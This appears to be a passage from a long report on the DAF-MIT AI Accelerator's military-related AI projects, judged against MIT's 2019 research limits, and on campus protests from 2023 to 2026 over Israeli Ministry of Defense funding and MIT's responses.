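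MultiFM is a project to interpret images for military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Most programs that interpret images from aircraft and satellites handle one kind of sensor and one task, so engineers have to rebuild them when either changes. Bill Freeman's team, which includes four of the five people named on the earlier radar project, wants a single model that combines radar, infrared, laser and ordinary images, identifies the relevant objects and estimates the uncertainty of its results. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator calls this an "autonomous decision assistant" for human decision-makers. The project description doesn't specify which decisions it would assist, but they could include where to send a rescue helicopter or what to bomb.

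Software from Gregory Wornell's team is meant to detect, identify and locate unknown radio transmitters, and to recover a wanted signal from interference. The stated uses include communications, signals intelligence (intercepting other people's transmissions) and electronic warfare (the military contest over the radio spectrum, including jamming). The first-phase description already included the last two, so the renewal did not add them.

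Interference also affects ordinary wireless networks. In one of the team's tests, 5G interference and noise together were about 60 times stronger than the wanted signal. A neural network got roughly one bit in a thousand wrong, while a standard method got at least one in ten wrong. Wornell's team has published the data, including recordings of signals whose structure the researchers don't know.

Edelman's newer project, HiFlight, predicts the airflow around vehicles that travel much faster than sound. Supercomputers can simulate this airflow accurately, but each run takes a lot of computing, and designers need to compare many shapes and flight conditions. They can instead train a surrogate, a machine-learning model that imitates the simulation. HiFlight's researchers also build physical laws into the training, which should make the predictions more reliable where data is sparse.

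*Open-Source High-Speed Flight Surrogate Modeling Framework* (Korenyi-Both, Falkiewicz and Jones, 2024) describes the forerunner. One test used 800 rough calculations and 400 accurate simulations for a cone-shaped body. A first model learned to predict the rough results, and a second learned to turn them into accurate ones. On simulations held back from training, the predictions had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and the model could make more than 1,000 predictions a second.

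Tyler Korenyi-Both did this work, on a problem from his home unit, while he was an Air Force fellow at the accelerator. He is now a liaison on HiFlight, and his co-author Matthew Jones is its Lincoln lead. Korenyi-Both and colleagues call high-speed vehicles "crucial for national defense and space exploration" and report that they delivered the software to the Air Force for "real-world projects", which they don't identify. Hypersonic missiles and returning spacecraft both travel at these speeds, and HiFlight's description doesn't name a vehicle of either kind.

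HiFlight also fits Hamilton's rule poorly, because its description mentions no use to society. Space exploration may have counted as one, or the rule may have lapsed since 2021. The renewal announcement still referred to challenges important to both the Air Force and society, but it did not repeat his requirement that every project be useful to society.

### Five projects against the 2019 limits

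The table compares these five projects with the three readings of what MIT ruled out in 2019. The author inferred the verdicts from public descriptions, and neither MIT nor the Air Force has published such an assessment.

| Project | MIT builds no weapon | Research doesn't feed directly into weapons development | Humanitarian ends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Intelligence Engine (weather) | Met | Met | Not met |
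| Robots for personnel recovery | Met | Met | Cannot be judged |
| MultiFM (images for ISR) | Met | Cannot be judged | Not met |
| Radio signals | Met | Cannot be judged | Not met |
| HiFlight (high-speed flight) | Met | Cannot be judged | Not met |

All five projects fit the loosest reading, because the teams make software, data and rescue robots. They don't fit the humanitarian reading, since even the weather project exists partly to support Air Force missions. The robots are the only doubtful case, because rescuing a pilot from enemy territory is humanitarian in one sense and plainly military in another.

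The middle column matters most. None of the five projects clearly fails that test, and the evidence does not support calling any of them weapons research. But the descriptions of three projects omit the detail that would settle the matter. For HiFlight, that detail is which Air Force projects received the software. The radio research would fail the test if Wornell's team were adapting its methods for a particular jammer, provided a jammer counts as a weapon.

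MultiFM is harder to classify. Only weapons development counts against a project, so MultiFM would pass even if analysts used it to choose targets for existing aircraft. It would fail if the team were tuning the model for a missile's guidance system, but nothing public suggests that they are.

Open publication helps only a little here. The accelerator runs public competitions in which outsiders can test their methods on its data. For one on how satellites manoeuvre, 126 teams registered and 35 submitted entries. Outsiders can inspect the technique, but they can't see how the Air Force uses it. Some data is also too sensitive for general release, including records from an Air Force pilot-training simulator, for which the accelerator drew up data-use agreements.

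### Training Air Force personnel

The accelerator also teaches. By 2021 MIT staff were teaching courses for generals, squadron commanders and civilian executives, and an intensive coding course for a smaller group. In August 2025 the Air Force Test Pilot School sent students and staff to Cambridge for two weeks. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) reports that the participants came from the communities that fly the MQ-9 drone, the B-52 bomber and the F-35 fighter. They programmed MIT's RACECAR, a small robotic car, and applied machine learning to flight testing, for example to spot anomalies. The school plans to return each summer and to hold its winter course at Stanford.

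Teaching a bomber crew to test AI helps the Air Force bring AI into combat aircraft, though it is not weapons research in any ordinary sense. Zuber had been open about this part of the agreement in 2019, when she said that MIT researchers would "help train Air Force personnel in applications of AI".

The Phantom fellowship falls between teaching and research. Military and civilian staff spend five months at the accelerator, each working on a problem from their own unit or career field. *Phantoms translating real-world operational constraints into innovative solutions* (Leonard, 2026) describes several of their projects. Aaron Kenyon wrote a program that schedules MQ-9 training flights in seconds, a job that takes a human scheduler several hours a day. Ethan Jackman was improving the early design of hypersonic vehicles. Joshua Yin, a Marine, was building a system to draft legal memoranda with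 verified citations.

Gavin McCormick's project sounds closest to targeting. Military classification programs often have to be completely retrained when a new "target class" appears, but his design adds the class without full retraining. Leonard connects the work with electronic warfare and signals intelligence, where a target may be a type of transmitter rather than something to attack.

Korenyi-Both's fellowship work led to a project under an MIT professor. An idea can therefore start in a military unit and become campus research without anyone at MIT proposing it first. MIT could reasonably argue that the fellows' projects are not its own, but his case weakens that argument.

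### From disaster relief to "war-winning capabilities"

Rus, the programme's MIT director, put more emphasis on national security at the agreement's renewal in 2024 than she had at its start. When MIT News announced the agreement in 2019, she said the Air Force was interested in disaster relief and medical preparedness. At the renewal she was "especially excited about the potential applications for strengthening national security". She also repeated her hope that the technology would bring positive change in the world, and the announcement again gave disaster response and medical readiness as examples.

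The Air Force went much further in its account of a March 2026 technology-transfer forum. Colonel Scott Ruppel, then the accelerator's Air Force director, wanted the day to "deliver meaningful capability to the warfighter". Leonard quotes Air Force Materiel Command's mandate, which includes developing "war-winning capabilities", and treats that mandate as the standard for every innovation effort.

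This language is the Air Force's: Leonard, an Air Force captain, wrote the article for the accelerator's Air Force website and quotes no professor from the MIT campus. In November 2026, MIT still promised on its own site that the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator would improve Air Force operations "while also addressing broader societal needs", almost exactly as it had in 2019. The Air Force was already talking about national security challenges in 2019, so some of the contrast comes from comparing MIT's gentlest early phrases with the Air Force's most martial recent ones.

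The forum is better evidence of change than the vocabulary. Seven project teams presented their work to potential Pentagon users, and industry engineers and licensing specialists also took part. Jordan Mizerak, a technology manager at Lincoln Laboratory, explained how government and companies can take over research, and showed how close each current project was to practical use. He stressed that Lincoln is not a production shop, so somebody else has to turn a prototype into equipment.

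Leonard doesn't identify the seven teams or any company that came. The teams' work may have led to nothing closer to weapons than better weather forecasts. But the accelerator itself introduces its researchers to military users and companies that might use the research in weapons, which makes it harder for MIT to call any such connection indirect.

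## Student protests and MIT's replies, 2023 to 2026

The student campaign against research paid for by the Israeli Ministry of Defense grew out of protests over the war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. The campaign is linked to the accelerator because its main target became Daniela Rus, the accelerator's MIT director. Campaigners focused on her because the ministry was a sponsor of one of her other projects, and they did not mention the US Air Force programme in their best-known op-ed or their 2025 answer to MIT's president. In defending Rus, MIT explained more fully than it had in 2019 why it allows military-funded research on campus.

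### Votes and an encampment in spring 2024

In March 2024, 63.7 per cent of voters in an undergraduate referendum called on MIT to cut research and financial ties with the ministry immediately, according to a campaigner writing in The Tech (2024). The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* instead describes the question as a call for the student union to advocate a ceasefire. The graduate student union's referendum, which passed in April with 70.5 per cent, is therefore clearer evidence of what students thought about the research.

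On 21 April protesters pitched tents on Kresge lawn, in the middle of the campus. Their negotiators asked MIT to end the Israeli grants and give the affected researchers transitional funding. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth (2024), wrote in *An update* that administrators had explained how MIT reviews research funding and had looked for a response consistent with academic freedom.

The talks failed, and early on 10 May police cleared the lawn. They arrested ten people who had stayed after four warnings, according to Kornbluth's (2024) message to the university, *Actions this morning*. Dozens of students received interim suspensions. GBH reported that Sam Ihns, a graduate student, rejected the academic freedom argument by quoting MIT protesters of 1968, who had held that the principle "people should not kill other people" mattered more than freedom of research.

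Four days later, the office of MIT Chancellor Melissa Nobles published a Q&A that gave "compelling reasons not to unilaterally terminate active research agreements" that individual investigators had made in compliance with law and policy.

People who read the chancellor's answers gave different figures for the ministry's funding. The Intercept reported three active contracts totalling $180,000. In *A response to President Kornbluth's letter to the alumni community* (2024), published in The Tech, alumni James Risbey and Ali Ishtiaque cited the same document for two remaining grants and an estimate of about $4 million. *Research for human rights abuses* (2024), a campaigner's column in The Tech, put the standing budget at $1.6 million, or about 0.03 per cent of MIT's research budget. These figures probably cover different periods or count different things, but by any of them the ministry was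 a minor sponsor.

### The op-ed about Daniela Rus

The MIT Coalition for Palestine, an alliance of campus groups, first wrote to Rus in March 2024. On 22 October some of its members took a second letter to her office at CSAIL, where they chanted and handed out flyers. Police made arrests, and MIT's disciplinary committee charged eight students with assault, disorderly conduct, harassment and intimidation. The protesters, who deny any assault, gave this account in Mondoweiss' *Despite censorship and intimidation we continue to demand*. MIT keeps disciplinary cases private, so outsiders can't check the charges against its evidence.

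Two days after the protest, Prahlad Iyengar, a doctoral student, sent an email explaining it to graduate students in Rus's laboratory. According to the Middle East Studies Association (2024), MIT later cited the email as one of two incidents in a disciplinary case against him. The association, a scholarly society, complained of a lack of due process. The coalition says the case ended in a suspension that amounted to expulsion.

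The coalition published its op-ed in The Tech on 7 November, about a project called "Coreset Compression Algorithms". A coreset is a small part of a large data set, chosen so that a calculation on it gives nearly the same answer as a calculation on the whole. This lets a robot with little computing power handle more data. The coalition put the ministry's direct sponsorship at $425,000 since 2021, citing the Brown Book, MIT's annual list of research sponsors. It also quoted phrases such as "surveillance and vigilance" as examples of the applications the project was developing.

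Such phrases are reasonable evidence that the algorithms could have military uses. The op-ed went much further and described the Israeli drones that kill Palestinians as "streamlined by Rus's research", but it did not identify any drone that used her algorithms.

MIT's provost, Barnhart, and chancellor, Nobles, replied within about a week in *Letter regarding events at CSAIL*. They wrote that MIT had approved the project in accordance with US law and its own policy. They called the work "open and publishable" fundamental research that could improve robots in many fields, and said it was "simply untrue" that the research was proprietary or had one specific use. They wrote that the protests at CSAIL had become unacceptable, and that MIT had referred students to its disciplinary committee for targeting individuals.

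On 9 December The Tech retracted the op-ed. *NOTICE* (Montemayor, 2024) gave two reasons: growing hostility towards Rus and her laboratory, and "major factual inaccuracies" that the editors had found. According to the corrections, the US government funded the grant, under a contracting partnership with the Israeli ministry, and Rus did the work with the University of Haifa. The notice described the research as basic mathematics that could not be deployed in drones in the way the op-ed claimed.

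The correction about drones is a fair objection to the op-ed's worst exaggeration. The correction about money is less conclusive. The Intercept reported that the Israeli military had sponsored several MIT projects with US Defense Department funds, so the ministry could be the listed sponsor even if the money was originally American. The newspaper also wrote its corrections with guidance from Rus, the subject of the article, so they are not an independent check, though that doesn't make them wrong.

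The Tech then suspended its opinion section. An MIT spokesperson said the university had no part in either decision, since the newspaper is editorially and financially independent.

### The $3.7 million and the missing records

In December 2024 the coalition published a longer report, *MIT Science For Genocide*. It described Israeli-funded work on algorithms for drone swarms that pursue escaping targets, underwater surveillance, and helping military aircraft evade missiles. The report counted more than $3.7 million from the ministry since 2015, based on MIT's internal grant-tracking software. The Air Force had planned to spend about that much on the accelerator every three months.

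The report and The Intercept's coverage of it give stronger evidence of who paid for the research than of what happened to the results. For example, The Intercept connected research on drone swarms with armed quadcopters in Gaza, but did not trace any MIT algorithm to those quadcopters.

The campaigners cared more about the sponsor's conduct than about the small sums it paid. In their October column, they listed the US Defense Department among MIT's sponsors but did not ask MIT to refuse its money. They singled out the Israeli ministry as the only foreign military that paid for research there. Some objected more widely, including Mila Halgren, a postdoctoral associate who later urged MIT's students and staff to oppose "the U.S.–Israeli war machine".

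Information about sponsors then became harder to get. Rich Solomon, a graduate student who worked on the report, told The Intercept that MIT cut off access to the grant software after the students began looking further into it. In early June 2025, MIT's finance office discontinued the Brown Book and deleted it from its website, as The Tech's *Office of the Vice President of Finance removes access* (2025) reported. MIT said the change brought its financial reporting into line with "typical practice" and still met federal requirements.

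According to The Tech (2025), paid researchers can ask their supervisors who funds their own work, and other people can check the acknowledgements in papers. MIT said past issues of the Brown Book would remain in its archives, but students complained that the library's copies stopped at 2004. Aaliya Hussain, a former member of a suspended pro-Palestinian group, called the Pounds panel of 1969 flawed but "far more honest and open" than MIT today.

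MIT didn't give the protests as its reason for the deletion, which also affected people with other concerns, including students who tracked money from fossil fuel companies. MIT defends military-funded research by pointing out that anyone can read the results, but it now gives outsiders less help finding out who paid for them.

### Kornbluth's letter and the students' answer

On 3 July 2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, presented a report that accused MIT laboratories of "weapons and surveillance research" for the Israeli ministry. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, so the accusation was her own finding and not a UN decision.

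Three days later, somebody spray-painted the Stata Center, which houses CSAIL, with threats against Israelis who had served in the military. A group called Direct Action Movement for Palestinian Liberation signed the graffiti. In August, police arrested a suspect who had no affiliation with the university, according to MIT's *Statement on arrest of vandalism suspect*.

Kornbluth wrote to the whole university on 8 July, and the Boston television station WHDH published the letter. She offered "a firm defense" of Rus, whose work she called "open, publishable, fundamental research", and denied that it was "designed for conflict". She added that the disputed grant had run for a fixed four years and had ended as planned in November 2024, not because of pressure. The Tech had printed the op-ed that month.

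The students answered the next day in *Dorm Spam Response to Sally 07/09/25* (2025). They wrote that an engineer at Elbit Systems, a large Israeli arms company, had co-authored one of Rus's ministry-funded papers, and that Rus's collaborator at Haifa had presented their algorithms to the company. They also said that at least three other Israeli military grants at MIT were still running. They asked Rus to pledge publicly not to work with the Israeli military again.

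If the students described the link with Elbit correctly, an arms company was close to the research and probably interested in it, but this does not show that Rus designed the algorithm for a weapon. Kornbluth does not address the company in her letter.

Another professor, Markus Buehler of the civil engineering department, did give up a grant. The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* reported in September 2025 that he had withdrawn that summer, shortly after a student group publicised the grant on Instagram. Halgren called it one of the only known cases of student pressure ending a tie to Israel. MIT did not comment, and Buehler is not known to have explained his decision. The timing supports the students' account, but no other account is available.

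Students had found Buehler's grant through a loophole in the restricted database. MIT then tightened access again and warned that unauthorised use could lead to discipline. In August, MIT police issued a trespass order against a lecturer and former student, citing unauthorised access to data.

### What MIT's replies answer

MIT had good reason to call the work open. The protesters drew much of their evidence from Rus's published papers and did not show that she had withheld any results for the Israeli ministry's use. But their main charge was that the research helped a military, which could be true even if all the results were published.

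Calling the research fundamental, with many applications, comes closer to answering the criticism. A method for compressing data isn't a weapon, and the op-ed blurred the difference. But "many applications" can include military ones, and Kornbluth denied only that the research was designed for conflict, not that it could be useful in one. This defence would be harder to make for the accelerator, given Hamilton's rule that every project needed a military use.

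The students accused MIT of betraying its own principles, a charge that the provost and chancellor's point about lawful approval mostly doesn't address. Risbey and Ishtiaque did suggest, based on an International Court of Justice ruling, that MIT's leaders might be criminally culpable, but The Tech's editors pointed out that the court's rulings do not lead to criminal convictions.

MIT argued that investigators make their own agreements, but if the university won't end a grant, its opponents have to persuade the professor who holds it. The coalition wrote to Rus, then to her students, and then went to her office, but MIT treated much of this as unacceptable targeting. Kornbluth had said that asking about someone's research and funding was acceptable but must not become intimidation. That distinction is sensible, and threatening graffiti is clearly intimidation. It is much harder to judge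 the email to Rus's students, which the coalition says offered support and a "safe space" to discuss her research.

None of these replies addresses the objection to the sponsor itself. The students wrote in their July 2025 answer that taking the Israeli military's money would be wrong even for research on climate or Alzheimer's disease, because they held that military responsible for genocide. MIT Jews for Collective Liberation's *Statement on Protests* likewise called the Israeli government's involvement an exploitation of "academic freedom". MIT's public letters neither disputed the students' judgment of Israel nor argued that a university shouldn't make such judgments about sponsors.

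### Russia, Saudi Arabia and China

The critics' best example of MIT overruling its researchers' choice of sponsor was its 2022 break with Russia's Skolkovo Institute (Skoltech). According to the October column in The Tech, the decision closed 45 grants worth $14 million in total and affected 26 research groups. By the column's figures, the Israeli grants were worth about a ninth as much. The chancellor's office said in 2024 that there were compelling reasons not to overrule investigators in this way, but MIT had already done so with the Skoltech grants, on a larger scale.

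MIT had helped to found Skoltech and had an institutional relationship to end, whereas the chancellor's office described the Israeli grants as agreements with individual investigators. That difference may justify a different procedure, but it does less to explain why academic freedom protected one group of professors and not the other.

The Intercept also reported that MIT ended partnerships with the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2020, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and that it gives projects with Saudi or Chinese funding an extra review for human rights risks. A 2022 MIT report on China advised against collaborations that might contribute to abuses by foreign governments "against their own citizens". Read literally, this wouldn't cover Israel's conduct towards people in Gaza, who are not its citizens, though it's hard to see why citizenship should matter morally.

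The critics relied most on the Suri report, which a faculty committee finished in December 2020 after the Epstein scandal. It proposed "red light" questions that should stop an engagement, including whether the partner has engaged in, supported or funded gross violations of human rights. The critics argued in their column that the ministry plainly failed this test. But they also admitted that MIT had never formally adopted the report, which undercuts their claim that MIT policy "demands" an end to the grants.

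Risbey and Ishtiaque found firmer support in a letter Reif wrote about Epstein's donations. Reif had told the university that faculty "are not 'on their own'" and that their decisions about gifts were subject to MIT's principles.

MIT is not known to have answered these comparisons in detail. According to the column, an administrator told student negotiators that the Suri report probably did not apply because of the "nuance of the situation". When The Intercept sent specific questions about the coalition's report, a spokesperson referred the publication to MIT's statements condemning harassment. MIT may have a good reason for treating the Israeli ministry differently from Skoltech, but it has not given one in its public letters.

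### The Pentagon cancels fellowships

Other critics thought MIT had been too soft on the protesters. Pierre's *MIT Jewish Alumni Group Urges Action on Campus Antisemitism After Smear Campaign* describes an open letter that asked Kornbluth to deal with harassment on campus after the attacks on Rus. In June 2025 a former doctoral student, a mathematics instructor and a Jewish civil rights group sued MIT, alleging that it had failed to act against antisemitism. MIT replied that it rejects antisemitism. MIT's *Fact Sheet* lists suspensions, expulsions, campus bans and the permanent derecognition of a student organisation among the penalties that followed the protests.

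MIT said it also joined other universities in a federal lawsuit to block cuts to the research funding they receive from the Pentagon.

Students had objected to MIT's military ties, but on 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused MIT and other leading universities of "woke indoctrination" and of becoming factories of "military disdain". His memo cancelled seven Senior Service College fellowships at MIT, graduate-level places for senior officers, from the 2026–27 academic year, though officers already enrolled could finish. Harvard lost 21 fellowships and Johns Hopkins 11, according to The Tech's *Pentagon to cut senior officer fellowship programs at MIT, other top schools*.

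MIT answered by stressing its value to the armed forces. Its spokesperson, Kimberly Allen, said that more than 12,000 officers had received their commissions through MIT and that its programmes in computer science, naval engineering and nuclear science were "critical to modern defense". The next day MIT filled its homepage with links about its military work.

Seven months earlier Kornbluth had denied that Rus's research was designed for conflict. The two statements are compatible, because a university can do fundamental research that its country's military badly needs. But MIT described its research to the students as general and to the Pentagon as useful to defence, and both descriptions fit the accelerator.

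Hegseth's order doesn't appear to have affected the accelerator. In a video he promised to cancel "all Department of War attendance" at MIT and similar universities, which, taken literally, might have covered the airmen who work in Cambridge, but the memo was narrower. *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* (Ma, 2026) notes that some of the listed universities were military partners on AI and gives the Army's AI centre at Carnegie Mellon as an example, but does not mention the accelerator.

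On 19 March, less than three weeks after the memo, the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator announced its technology-transfer forum and introduced two Space Force members who had joined its Phantom fellowship. In May, *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator* (Jamison, 2026) reported on a similar programme at Stanford.

In November 2026 Rus was still the MIT director of the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, while Colonel Mark Weems had replaced Colonel Scott Ruppel as its Air Force director. The five-year renewal of 2024 should keep the programme running until about 2029.
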